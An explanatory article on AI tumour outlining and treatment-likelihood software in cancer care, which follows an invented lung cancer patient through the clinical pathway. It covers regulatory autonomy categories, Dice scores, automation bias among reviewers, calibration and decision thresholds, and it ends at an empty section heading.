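# AI tumour outlines and treatment likelihoods: what the software may tell clinicians and what clinicians must decide

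## What does the AI do, and what does the clinician decide, between the scan and the treatment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) software can be used at every stage of cancer care that involves a scan. Some programs draw the boundary of a tumour or a healthy organ on the image. Clinicians call this boundary an outline, or contour, and drawing it segmentation. Other programs estimate a treatment likelihood, the probability that a given treatment will help or harm a given patient. Both can serve as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations for the clinician's decision about a particular patient. Much of this software is also legally a medical device, a product with a medical purpose that does not work mainly by acting on the body's chemistry or immune system, as drugs do.

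Most of the AI devices that United States regulators have authorised work with images. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 records on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of these devices between September 1995 and December 2025. Of these, 1,094 (76.5%) had gone through the agency's radiology panel. In 2025 alone, 331 records were added. A new version of a program can get its own record, so there are more records than products. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 records by June 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology, and estimated that the full list covered 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the records are for scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI. The software in these machines typically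 cleans up the image or positions the patient and gives no separate diagnostic result.

The list also gives a rough idea of what the devices do. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) sorted 1,357 FDA listings by function in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*. Interpretation of images and signals, where they placed outlining programs, made up 57.5%. Decision support and prediction made up 28.0%, but that group includes both risk scores and programs that only send an alert about an urgent scan. Treatment planning made up 7.7%. These counts don't show how many hospitals use the devices, or how many of the devices estimate whether a cancer treatment will work.

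### One patient, from scan to treatment

Helen Marsh, an invented patient, is 67, used to smoke, and has had a cough for two months. Her doctor sends her for a CT scan, which uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture of the chest.

Detection software searches Mrs Marsh's scan and marks two places: a mass in the upper part of the right lung and a small bright dot near the heart. *Artificial intelligence for clinical oncology* (Kann, Hosny and Aerts, 2021) lists several such programs that the FDA had authorised since 2016 for finding small growths in the lung, including some that alert radiologists to regions they may have overlooked. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* (Koh, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2022) reports that radiologists performed better and read scans faster when they used one such model. The radiologist agrees about the mass and dismisses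 the dot, which is a blood vessel seen end-on. Nobody signs anything at this point or knows yet whether the mass is cancer.

Next the software outlines the mass. It classes each voxel, the smallest block of the three-dimensional image, as tumour or not, and calculates a longest diameter of 52 millimetres. The radiologist sees that the program has included some collapsed lung, which lies against one side of the tumour and looks much the same on CT. She redraws that stretch and the diameter drops to 46 millimetres. The difference matters because 50 millimetres is one of the sizes at which a lung tumour moves up a category in the staging system, and doctors choose treatments partly by stage. Koh and colleagues recommend that an experienced radiologist check outlines in this way. They also point out that people who trace tumours by hand can differ a good deal from one another, so her outline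 is not a perfect standard either.

The radiologist then writes and signs her report. Software can fill in the measurements, fetch earlier scans for comparison and draft some of the text. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) also describes a check in which a program compares the radiologist's report with the software's own findings and raises an alert only where the two disagree. Her signature covers the whole report, including anything the software contributed. The report describes a 46-millimetre mass, suspicious for cancer, with an enlarged lymph node beside it. The diagnosis has to wait for a biopsy. The pathologist who signs it finds non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, which has reached the lymph node.

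Her doctors could now give drugs to shrink the tumour and then operate, or give radiotherapy with chemotherapy and not operate. A program takes the outline, computes features inside it such as size, brightness, texture and sharpness of the margin, and converts them into a probability that drugs before surgery will shrink the tumour substantially. For Mrs Marsh the probability is 30%. An error in the outline would affect the features and therefore the 30%. Koh and colleagues describe this sequence as a typical research workflow and cite work on predicting how her type of cancer responds to chemotherapy before surgery. In 2022 they judged that such predictions were promising but had not held up widely enough outside the original studies to have much of a role in practice.

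No one signs off on the 30% estimate, and it is not enough on its own to decide whether to give the drugs. Someone has to judge how large a chance of benefit would justify the side effects and the delay to surgery. This minimum probability is called the decision threshold, and the scan contains no information about what it should be.

A tumour board, a regular meeting of cancer specialists, discusses the case. A surgeon, a medical oncologist (who treats cancer with drugs), a radiation oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist look at the images and the 30%. Software could in principle make a recommendation here too. IBM tried to build a general guide to cancer care in its Watson project, but Kann and colleagues report that its limited agreement with oncologists' recommendations, and the resulting distrust, held it back. They expect more from programs that each do one task at one step. Mrs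 Marsh's board, most of whose members have never met her, leans towards drugs and then surgery, and the chair records this as a recommendation.

The conversation with her changes the plan. She looks after a husband with dementia, and she fears a long recovery from chest surgery more than the somewhat higher chance of the cancer coming back that her doctors have described. None of the programs had this information. Her oncologist explains the 30% and what it leaves out, they agree on radiotherapy with chemotherapy, and she signs the consent form.

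For radiotherapy, Mrs Marsh has a new scan for planning, and software outlines the tumour again. It also outlines the organs at risk, which are healthy organs close enough for the radiation to harm, such as the heart and the gullet. The radiologist used the earlier outline to get a measurement, but these outlines determine where the radiation dose goes. The radiation oncologist corrects and approves them. Planning software then works out an arrangement of beams to fit the outlines, and the oncologist approves that too. It is still undecided whether to change the plan if the tumour shrinks during the weeks of treatment.

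Between the scan and the treatment, people mostly sign finished documents, such as the report, the biopsy result, the consent form and the radiotherapy plan. No one signs separately for the detection marks, the diameter or the 30% that go into those documents. Whether a person has judged these marks and numbers depends a good deal on how the department arranges the work.

### Ways of combining a reader with AI

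Mrs Marsh's radiologist had the software's marks on her screen while she read the scan. Kocak and Cuocolo call this concurrent decision support and place it at the low end of AI autonomy, since the radiologist writes the report and can use or ignore the marks. They describe an international study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations with and without AI assistance. With assistance, the readers caught 96.8% of significant cancers, compared with 94.3% without it, and correctly cleared 50.1% of patients who had no such cancer, compared with 46.7%. But the marks also change where a reader looks, and they make automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily or to miss what it does not flag.

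A department can instead hide the software's marks until the radiologist has formed her own view. The software then serves as a second reader, and she goes back only to the places where its marks differ from her reading. Kocak and Cuocolo expect this arrangement to cause less automation bias but take more time. They also expect readers to stop paying attention to the alerts if many are false.

In some breast screening programmes, two people read every mammogram, and the same AI software could in principle replace the second reader in most cases or add a check after both. One simulation, based on past records of more than 280,000 examinations, used the software in place of the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. A second person read only the disagreements, which reduced the number of second human readings by as much as 87% while maintaining performance. A separate study in routine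 practice kept both human readers and used the software to check every woman they had both cleared. If the software flagged her, an arbitrator looked again. This arrangement found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened. The simulation is weaker evidence, since real first readers might behave differently if they knew that software would usually be the only check on them.

In triage, software sorts examinations so that some are read sooner, by fewer people or by nobody. The mildest form only reorders the queue. At one hospital service that Kocak and Cuocolo cite, moving scans with suspected lung clots up the list cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for patients who had a clot. In a simulation with chest X-rays, the average time saved was larger, but the longest waits could grow unless the department took precautions. Patients whose clot or tumour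 the software misses stay further back in the queue.

Software can also finalise the scans it rates as normal with high confidence, while radiologists read the rest and audit a sample of those the software finalised. Autonomous AI goes furthest, because its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. Kocak and Cuocolo class fully automatic reporting as conceptual and not yet clinically viable, though regulators have begun to allow narrow exceptions.

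### Approving each case and supervising the system

People often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". The term is more useful if it means strictly that a person must review or approve the software's output before it affects a patient. A consultant who audits fifty outlines a month does valuable work, but she is in the loop for Mrs Marsh only if she sees Mrs Marsh's outline before treatment.

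Device regulators have a vocabulary for the difference. It comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

- **Non-autonomous:** a user considers the output while making the decision, as the radiologist did when she redrew the edge.
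- **Supervised:** the output affects the next step without anyone's approval, while a user watches and can intervene or stop the device. Outlines that went straight into planning unless somebody halted them would fit here.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect without a user in some cases only, for example when the software filters out normal scans and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
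- **Autonomous:** the output affects the next clinical step with no user intervention.

Under conditional autonomy, a clinician may not review every patient, though it is easy to mistake for full human review. IMDRF gives the example of a program that searches health records for early signs of diabetes and shows a clinician every patient above a certain score. The clinician is not shown the patients below that score, and IMDRF notes that for them there may be no decision at all. A lung program that filtered out normal scans would have the same gap. If it had rated Mrs Marsh's scan as normal, no radiologist would have had the chance to disagree.

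### The regulators' scale from informing to treating

Autonomy concerns who acts on the output, but regulators have also tried to grade how much the output matters to the decision. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes software that informs clinical management, software that drives it, and software that treats or diagnoses. Software informs management when it sets out options or gathers information without triggering immediate or near-term action. It drives management when clinicians use its output to guide the next test or treatment, for instance as an aid to diagnosis or for triage. It treats or diagnoses when its output leads to immediate or near-term action, because it supplies the diagnosis or delivers therapy through a connected device. This role and the seriousness of the patient's condition together determine the software's category, from I (lowest impact) to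 IV (highest).

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Lung cancer belongs in the top row because it threatens life and calls for major treatment. The lower rows are based partly on IMDRF's assumption that when a condition is less pressing, the user has an opportunity to detect a wrong recommendation. Experiments would have to show whether users with enough time do detect errors. IMDRF also says that the scale is not a regulatory classification, and American, European and British law each have their own tests.

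The outline is hard to classify because it contains no advice. IMDRF's 2025 vocabulary lists segmented organs and tissues as data, which it regards as typically more objective than a clinical interpretation, and treats segmentation as a step midway through a task. That points to the "informs" column, and so to category II for a cancer patient. But IMDRF's worked examples from 2014 include a radiotherapy planning system that tailors its settings to a particular tumour, and they put it in category III because it drives the treatment of a critical condition. Mrs Marsh's second outline goes into a system of this kind. A program also keeps its own category when it is a module inside a larger product, so the maker of an outlining module could argue that the module only informs treatment while the planning system around it drives it. The most sensible reading is probably that the radiologist's outline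 informs treatment and the planning outline drives it, because the beams will follow the planning outline unless somebody changes it.

A likelihood is closer to the treatment decision than an outline is. IMDRF groups probabilities and predictions with diagnoses and recommended treatments, under clinical interpretation or intervention. Its older examples are less consistent. A colorectal cancer risk score used to plan prevention for high-risk people counts as driving management and is in category III. A risk score for stroke or heart disease has an almost identical description, but IMDRF puts it in category II under the criterion for software that only informs. Since regulators classified two such similar outputs differently, we can't classify Mrs Marsh's 30% likelihood from the definitions alone.

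IMDRF bases a program's category on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients that the maker states for it. At the patient's tumour board, the 30% figure was one fact among many, and the specialists could give it as much weight as they liked, so it informed their decision. If the hospital had a rule to offer drugs before surgery to every patient above 25%, the same figure from the same software would determine the next treatment offered. The program's category would stay the same, because the hospital's rule wouldn't change the use stated by the maker.

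## How does software outline a tumour, and how much of the treatment does the outline settle?

Programs like the ones that outlined Mrs Marsh's tumour depend on outlines drawn by specialists, who mark the boundary by hand on hundreds of scans. Developers use each drawing to label every voxel as tumour or not tumour. They then adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with very many numerical settings, until its labels come close to those based on the specialists' drawings. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), which advises British radiotherapy departments, also describes an older method called atlas software. It stores outlined scans from 20 or more patients and stretches those outlines to fit each new scan.

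### How a network learns where the edge is

Scharn (2026), in *Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy*, worked with a fairly typical network for cancers at the back of the throat. Its developers had 524 pairs of scans from seven medical centres, with expert outlines of the tumours. Each pair combined a CT scan with a PET scan, which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The developers used 452 pairs for training and tuning and kept the other 72, all from France, for testing. Training repeats one cycle many times:

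1. The network takes in the scans and gives every voxel a probability of being tumour. At first the settings are arbitrary, so the probabilities are too.
2. A formula called the loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the expert's labels. This network used cross-entropy, which adds −ln(p) for each voxel, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A tumour voxel adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gave it a 90% chance of being tumour, and 2.3 if the network gave it 10%.
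3. The training program works out whether a small increase in each setting would raise or lower the loss, and moves each setting slightly in the direction that lowers it. This network has about 1.2 million settings.

The settings stay fixed for a new patient. The software marks every voxel whose tumour probability exceeds a cut-off, often 50%, and draws the outline around the marked voxels.

The network therefore learns where specialists drew lines, which may differ from where the cancer stops. If they habitually drew generous outlines, it will too. The finished outline also does not show how uncertain the network was, because a voxel with a probability of 51% falls on the same side of the line as one with 99%. Mrs Marsh's first outline included some collapsed lung, which has much the same brightness as tumour on CT. The Royal College of Radiologists lists confusion between tissues of similar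 brightness among the common errors, along with failures caused by metal implants, earlier surgery and organs that a tumour has pushed out of place.

Small, rare tumours are even harder to outline. Moturu (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, describes a network that looks for tumours in children with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited condition that makes cancer much more likely. Of 675 whole-body MRI scans, only 27 showed a tumour. A network that labelled everything healthy would have been right almost everywhere, so the developers trained theirs on small patches of the scans, chosen so that about a quarter contained tumour. They also inserted artificial tumours. On the scans kept for testing, the network found 6 of 7 tumours but produced many false alarms. Across whole scans, the area it wrongly highlighted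 was between 50 and 20,000 times larger than the tumour area it correctly highlighted.

Most outlining software in hospitals draws healthy organs, whose shape and position vary less than a tumour's. Some products also draw regions that doctors often treat whole, such as the prostate, the breast or groups of lymph nodes. In November 2024 the Royal College of Radiologists reported that commercial systems did not yet outline the visible tumour for radiotherapy, and in 2026 Scharn still described the use of such tools for tumours as limited. By these accounts, Mrs Marsh's planning software is somewhat ahead of routine practice.

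### Why there is no single correct outline

Researchers judge an outline by comparing it with a reference that one expert, or a panel, drew by hand. They usually express the overlap as a Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) ÷ (volume of outline A + volume of outline B)

Identical outlines score 1 and outlines that do not touch score 0.

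Experts' outlines often score well below 1 when compared with one another. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies of how much clinicians' outlines differ. In one, eight radiation oncologists outlined tumours behind the nose in 20 patients by hand, and their agreement was 0.70. Agreement is much higher where the edge is obvious. In another study, it was 0.98 for the lungs but about 0.49 for the brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves running from the neck to the arm.

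The same clinician may also outline the same organ differently on different occasions. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) had two experienced oncologists outline the prostate by hand in 15 patients, then repeat this at least two weeks later without seeing their first outlines. The oncologists scored 0.78 against each other, and 0.86 and 0.83 against their own earlier outlines. A program that scores 0.80 against one expert may therefore do about as well as a second expert.

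A Dice score doesn't show where an error is or whether it matters. If a spherical tumour has a radius of 15 mm and its outline is 2 mm too small all round, the outline holds (13 ÷ 15)³, or about 65%, of the tumour and scores 2 × 0.65 ÷ (1 + 0.65), or about 0.79. If a tumour of the same volume has a spur holding 10% of the cancer, an outline that leaves out only the spur scores 2 × 0.9 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 0.95. Treatment planned on the second outline might leave part of the cancer untreated, even though most readers would call its score excellent.

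| Error in the outline | Share of tumour missed | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm too small all round, tumour radius 5 mm | 78% | 0.36 |
| 2 mm too small all round, tumour radius 15 mm | 35% | 0.79 |
| 2 mm too small all round, tumour radius 50 mm | 12% | 0.94 |
| Leaves out a spur holding 10% of the tumour | 10% | 0.95 |

The same 2 mm error lowers the Dice score far more for a small tumour than for a large one, so averages across tumours of different sizes mean little. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy*, a review of forty studies, judged the software's accuracy comparable to hand drawing partly because 34 of 39 studies reported scores above 0.7. An outline that missed 35% of a 15 mm tumour would also score above 0.7. The review recommends using Dice alongside other measures, such as the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest gap between the two edges,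 so it would reveal the missing spur.

Clinicians who review outlines often disagree with the scores. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reviewers rated one outline of a partly collapsed lung a failure despite good scores, and accepted some bladder and gullet outlines with poor scores. The paper's explanation is that an outline missing a slice at one end scores badly but takes little work to correct.

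### From the outline to the radiation dose

In radiotherapy the outline is the innermost of several layers:

- **Gross tumour volume:** the tumour that is visible on the scan.
- **Clinical target volume:** the visible tumour plus nearby tissue where cancer cells may have spread unseen.
- **Planning target volume:** the clinical target plus a margin for movement inside the body and for small differences in how the patient lies from day to day.

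The planning software aims to give the planning target the prescribed dose while keeping the organs at risk below their limits.

Suppose Mrs Marsh's oncologist adds 5 mm for unseen spread and 5 mm for movement. (Real margins vary with the cancer and the equipment.) The planning target around the sphere of 15 mm radius then has a radius of 25 mm. If the outline is 2 mm too small, that radius falls to 23 mm and the planning target loses 22% of its volume. The beams would still cover all of the visible tumour, but the allowance for spread and movement would shrink from 10 mm to 8 mm, and the plan would not show the change. The spur is a bigger problem. A finger-shaped spur 10 mm thick that held 10% of this tumour would be about 18 mm long. The margins would cover the first 10 mm, and the last 8 mm would get whatever dose fell outside the target.

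Checking the dose plan will not usually reveal such an error, because the software calculates the dose statistics on the volume as drawn. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) showed this with margins in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, using a prototype that outlines and plans prostate treatment automatically. They made 20 plans and deliberately entered the wrong margin in four of them, 3 mm instead of the 4 to 6 mm in the instructions. These four plans met their dose targets on the volumes as entered. On the correct volumes, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (the unit of radiation dose), below the required minimum of 57.

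Five medical physicists then reviewed all 20 plans. Two never commented on margins, so they missed every margin error. The other three caught every margin error but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans whose margins were right. Adding "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" to the names of the volumes did not help. Five physicists at one hospital is a small sample, and the errors were typing errors rather than bad outlines. Still, a wrong outline would probably be harder to catch at this stage than a wrong margin, which a reviewer can compare with a written instruction.

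Arjmandi and colleagues took plans built for an expert panel's outlines and recalculated how well they covered each oncologist's own outlines. In several cases, outlines that began as software drafts appeared better covered than hand-drawn ones, even though they matched the panel's less closely. The drafts had made the middle of the prostate too small, and a smaller target is easier to cover. When the researchers made a new plan for each outline, the differences in target coverage largely disappeared. They take this as evidence that small differences in outline rarely matter much once a planner can compensate. But if each new plan was scored on the outline it was built for, as their description suggests, the result mainly shows that planning software can fit a dose to almost any outline.

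The oncologist still chooses the prescribed dose and the margins, and decides which to reduce when the target touches an organ the beams could damage. After those choices, accepting the outline largely determines where the dose goes. According to *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer*, an inaccurate outline can leave part of the tumour uncovered, making the cancer more likely to return, or expose healthy tissue to harmful radiation.

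An outline used only to measure growth settles much less of the treatment, because no radiation beam follows it. If software draws a tumour 2 mm too small all round on two scans, a true change from 30 to 36 mm in diameter appears as a change from 26 to 32 mm. The measured growth is 6 mm either way. A consistent error partly cancels out in a comparison, and the oncologist will weigh the measurement with symptoms and other tests before changing treatment. Inconsistent errors can still mislead her, and so can an error near a staging boundary, as with Mrs Marsh's 52 mm.

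### What the software saves

The broadest assessment of time savings is *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. NICE's reviewers found 79 relevant studies, 52 of them only conference abstracts, and took data from 15. Reported savings ranged from 3 to 80 minutes per plan, but some of these figures excluded the time staff spent checking and editing. Clinical experts estimated 10 to 30 minutes. The software cost between £4 and £50 per plan, and NICE calculated that the most expensive would have to save a senior radiographer about 47 minutes to pay for itself, which is more than the experts estimated.

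Most of the outlines in the NICE evidence were ready to use or needed only minor edits. Those that needed major edits or were unusable tended to be of small structures, such as the optic nerve and the cochlea in the inner ear. One expert estimated that 90% to 95% of software outlines in the head and neck would be accurate. If so, a patient with 20 outlined structures would have one or two inaccurate outlines, which the reviewer would have to find.

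AI can speed up outlining without speeding up treatment. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, staff using AI typically finished the organ outlines on the day they started them, compared with a median of three days by hand. But the review took three days from start to end with AI instead of one, and the pathway as a whole took about as long as before. These are calendar days, which include time that outlines spent waiting for somebody, so they don't show whether reviewers looked harder.

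The evidence on consistency is stronger. Most of the studies that Darby and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians agreed more when they all edited a software outline than when they drew by hand. For the tumours behind the nose, agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The benefit was small or absent for some structures with vague edges, such as certain lymph node regions. Darby and colleagues warn that greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. If clinicians all leave the same mistake in a shared draft, their agreement rises. Only one of the 25 studies explicitly tested for automation bias.

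People can also respond to the same software in opposite ways. Moturu tested the whole-body MRI network with two radiologists, who looked for suspicious spots in children's scans. Each read 25 scans with the software's suspected tumours overlaid in red, then 25 different scans without the overlay. Both took longer on average with it. One marked more spots with the overlay (88, compared with 74 without), while the other marked fewer (22, compared with 59). They agreed on whether a child needed no follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy in 11 of 25 cases with the overlay and 10 of 25 without, so it barely changed how often they agreed. Since the two sets of scans were different and the overlay always came first, the software may not have caused some of these changes. Moturu concludes in the abstract that such assistance can improve detection by reducing missed tumours, but the reader study can't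 support that because it did not check the radiologists' marks against confirmed tumours.

### How strongly a ready-made outline pulls the reviewer

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of a draft outline affects the final outline or only how long reviewers take to correct it. The study involved 13 physicians at a German hospital. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient again at each session and adjust the plan to that day's anatomy. Software moves the earlier target outline onto the new scan, and a physician corrects it.

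The researchers chose 13 stretches of bladder target where two programs disagreed by more than 5 mm. They used nearby landmarks such as bone, rather than another person's drawing, to establish where the edge should have been. Each physician corrected both programs' outlines in separate sessions, without knowing which program had produced them. If the starting outline had made no difference, the correction that began from the worse outline would have ended up worse about half the time. It ended up worse in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%.

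On average, about 70% of the original error remained after correction, so a 10 mm error would typically leave 7 mm. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective removed essentially none of it. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience did somewhat better than newer colleagues. The physicians as a group made the larger change to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they didn't move it far enough. Combining all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline still left about 62% of the error, which suggests that a second and third reviewer who start from the same draft may add less protection than a department expects.

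This is the best evidence so far that a ready-made outline biases clinicians towards it, but it has limits. The researchers picked places where the programs differed badly, all at one hospital. The programs carried over an existing target outline and used AI only for the surrounding organs. The patients had also finished treatment, so nobody's care depended on the corrections. The stretches were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target, and wide margins made up for most of the error. After correction, 23% of the stretches would still have received too little dose with a 3 mm margin, but only 8% with a 7 mm margin. However, a main reason to use adaptive radiotherapy is to make those margins smaller.

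Arjmandi and colleagues found a similar effect with a neural network that outlined the prostate itself. Their two oncologists agreed with each other much more when they edited its drafts (0.89) than when they drew by hand (0.78). But their edited outlines were further from the one agreed by a panel of three experts. Across 25 patients, one oncologist's score against the panel fell from 0.85 by hand to 0.81 with the software, and the other's fell from 0.83 to 0.80. The unedited drafts scored 0.74, so editing improved them, but not to the level of the oncologists' hand-drawn outlines. For the bladder and hip bones, which have clear edges, edited drafts were generally at least as good as hand-drawn outlines.

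The researchers suggest that the oncologists may have trusted the drafts too much, or may have noticed the differences and judged them too small to be worth the time. The second would be reasonable, and the Royal College of Radiologists advises that an outline should need editing only if the change would affect the treatment plan. Both explanations would produce the same outlines, so researchers would need to ask clinicians which errors they had seen and left alone.

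### What the guidance asks of the reviewer

In September 2023, NICE provisionally allowed nine products into the NHS on the condition that a trained healthcare professional reviews every AI outline, and edits it as needed, before anyone uses it to plan treatment. The makers had to collect evidence on editing, time, dose and errors, and NICE undertook to review the guidance within three years. NICE considered the risk low with human review, partly because neither the studies nor its experts reported any harm to patients. That is weak reassurance, because errors that a reviewer misses seldom get reported, and NICE said it needed more evidence on outlining errors and harm. American and European authorisations for adaptive radiotherapy systems also assume that a clinician approves the outline, according to Guberina and colleagues.

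Under more detailed guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, whoever approves an outline is ultimately responsible for its clinical use. This is usually the oncologist, though a department can delegate the task to a trained radiographer or dosimetrist (a specialist in planning radiation doses). The reviewer should check each structure on every slice and from three directions, starting with the target and the organs closest to it. Departments should test the software on at least 20 local cases for each treatment protocol before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and should set aside working time for the checks. The College warns that some errors are hard to see because software outlines have smooth edges and plausible shapes.

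It also warns of anchoring, in which the first outline a reviewer sees unduly influences her judgement, and notes that she might judge the software's version differently if she had drawn the structure herself first. It doesn't require her to do so for every patient, which would use up most of the time saved, but it does suggest that clinicians draw some cases from scratch to keep their skills. NICE also worries about lost skills, since a person who can no longer draw an outline is poorly placed to correct one.

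Departments can also measure how much their staff change the software's outlines. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests comparing each one with the version the clinician approved. Doolan did this for four members of staff in a conference poster, *Detecting Automation Bias*, and found that three corrected outlines less than staff had when the department first tested the software. After Doolan showed staff the results, the average overlap between one person's approved outlines and the software's drafts fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within ten days, so that person was clearly editing more. The overlap doesn't show whether the edits improved the outlines, and a department would need independent reference outlines to find out.

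## How is a treatment likelihood calculated, and when does the number choose the treatment?

Mrs Marsh's 30% starts with measurements taken inside the outline of her tumour. In the simplest kind of program, each measurement has a weight, which the developers fit to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The program multiplies each of Mrs Marsh's measurements by its weight, adds the results into a score, s, and converts the score into a probability:

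probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and her score of −0.85 gives 30%. A neural network can use patterns in the image instead of hand-picked measurements, but it often converts its score to a percentage in the same way. Either way, what the number means depends on which outcome the developers recorded and which treatment those past patients had.

### Predicting the outcome and predicting the benefit

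Oncologists call an estimate prognostic if it concerns how a patient's disease will progress, and predictive if it concerns how much a particular treatment will change that. Suppose a man with prostate cancer has a 20% chance of the cancer spreading within ten years if he has radiotherapy alone, and a 19% chance if he also has hormone therapy. Another man's chances are 12% and 4%. The first man has the worse prognosis, but hormone therapy lowers his risk by only 1 percentage point, compared with 8 for the second man. A doctor who saw only the prognoses might well give hormone therapy to the first man, who would benefit less from it.

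Mrs Marsh's 30% falls somewhere between the two. It is her chance of substantial shrinkage if she takes the drugs, and since lung cancers rarely shrink untreated, most of that chance is probably due to the drugs. But a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer. The 30% also applies only to the drugs, not to the alternative of radiotherapy and chemotherapy. To compare the two plans, her doctors would need an estimate of the same outcome under each.

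Such estimates are hard to get because no patient has both treatments. Developers must compare different patients, and in ordinary hospital records, doctors have chosen each patient's treatment. Suppose hormone therapy halves every man's risk of spread, from 20% to 10% for high-risk men and from 4% to 2% for low-risk men. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 high-risk men and 20 of 100 low-risk men. The cancer will then spread in 8.4% of the treated men and 7.2% of the untreated men, so a program trained on these records could wrongly estimate that the therapy does harm. Developers could correct for the men's initial risk if the records captured it well, but records often leave out things the doctors noticed.

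A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment by chance, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* that researchers should therefore almost always validate a predictive model in a randomised trial of the treatment. A prognostic model doesn't need such a trial, which is partly why prognostic models are easier to produce.

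### Whether 30% means 30%

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted event happens. If a program gives 100 patients a 30% chance of responding to a drug, about 30 of them should respond. Here is an invented program that fails this check:

| Predicted chance of response | Patients | Expected responders | Actual responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 |
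| 30% | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 30 |

The program ranks the patients correctly, but every probability is twice as high as it should be, so a patient told 30% really has a chance of about 15%. A measure of accuracy based only on ranking would not reveal this fault, which could happen if the developers trained the program at a hospital with fitter patients. Conversely, a program that gave all 300 patients the average chance, about 17%, would be well calibrated overall but no help in telling them apart.

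Calibration is measured across groups of patients, so nobody can show from Mrs Marsh's outcome alone that her 30% was wrong. A predicted benefit is even harder to check, because nobody knows what would have happened to a patient on the other treatment. Researchers have to take trial patients with similar predicted benefits and compare those who got the treatment with those who did not.

### Where the threshold comes from

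Even a perfectly calibrated 30% does not settle whether to treat. Let p be the probability that the patient will benefit. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who will not benefit, including side effects and lost time. Let B be the gain from treating a patient who will benefit, after subtracting the side effects. If not treating counts as zero, the average result of treating is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

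Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero, so when p × B is greater than H − p × H. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, if the gain is four times the harm, and 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%, if the gain is 1.5 times the harm.

Suppose two patients each have a 30% chance of benefiting from drugs before surgery. The first is keen to have the operation and thinks a good response would be worth four times the burden, H, of taking the drugs for nothing. His average result is 0.3 × 4H − 0.7 × H, a gain of 0.5H, so treatment makes sense. The second, Mrs Marsh, puts the ratio at one and a half, partly because weeks of illness would make it hard to look after her husband. Her average result is 0.3 × 1.5H − 0.7 × H, a loss of 0.25H. Even if the software is right about both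 patients, they should choose differently. If it were miscalibrated and the real chance were 15%, the first patient should refuse the drugs too.

Medical evidence can show how often side effects happen and how long they last, but how much they matter depends on the patient. The formula is also a simplification, since benefits come in degrees and few patients could put a ratio on their preferences. Still, any fixed cut-off implies a ratio, so a hospital that offered the drugs to every patient above 25% would be assuming that the gain is three times the harm for all of them.

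The same is true of software that prints "high benefit" instead of a probability. Whoever set the cutoff for "high" made a value judgement about how much harm to some patients is acceptable to benefit others. The developers may have set it for purely statistical reasons and never discussed the ratio of harm to benefit it implies, but a clinician who follows the label still applies that ratio. In a case about credit scores, the European Union's highest court treated a score that others rely on heavily as a decision in itself.

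### A test for choosing hormone therapy

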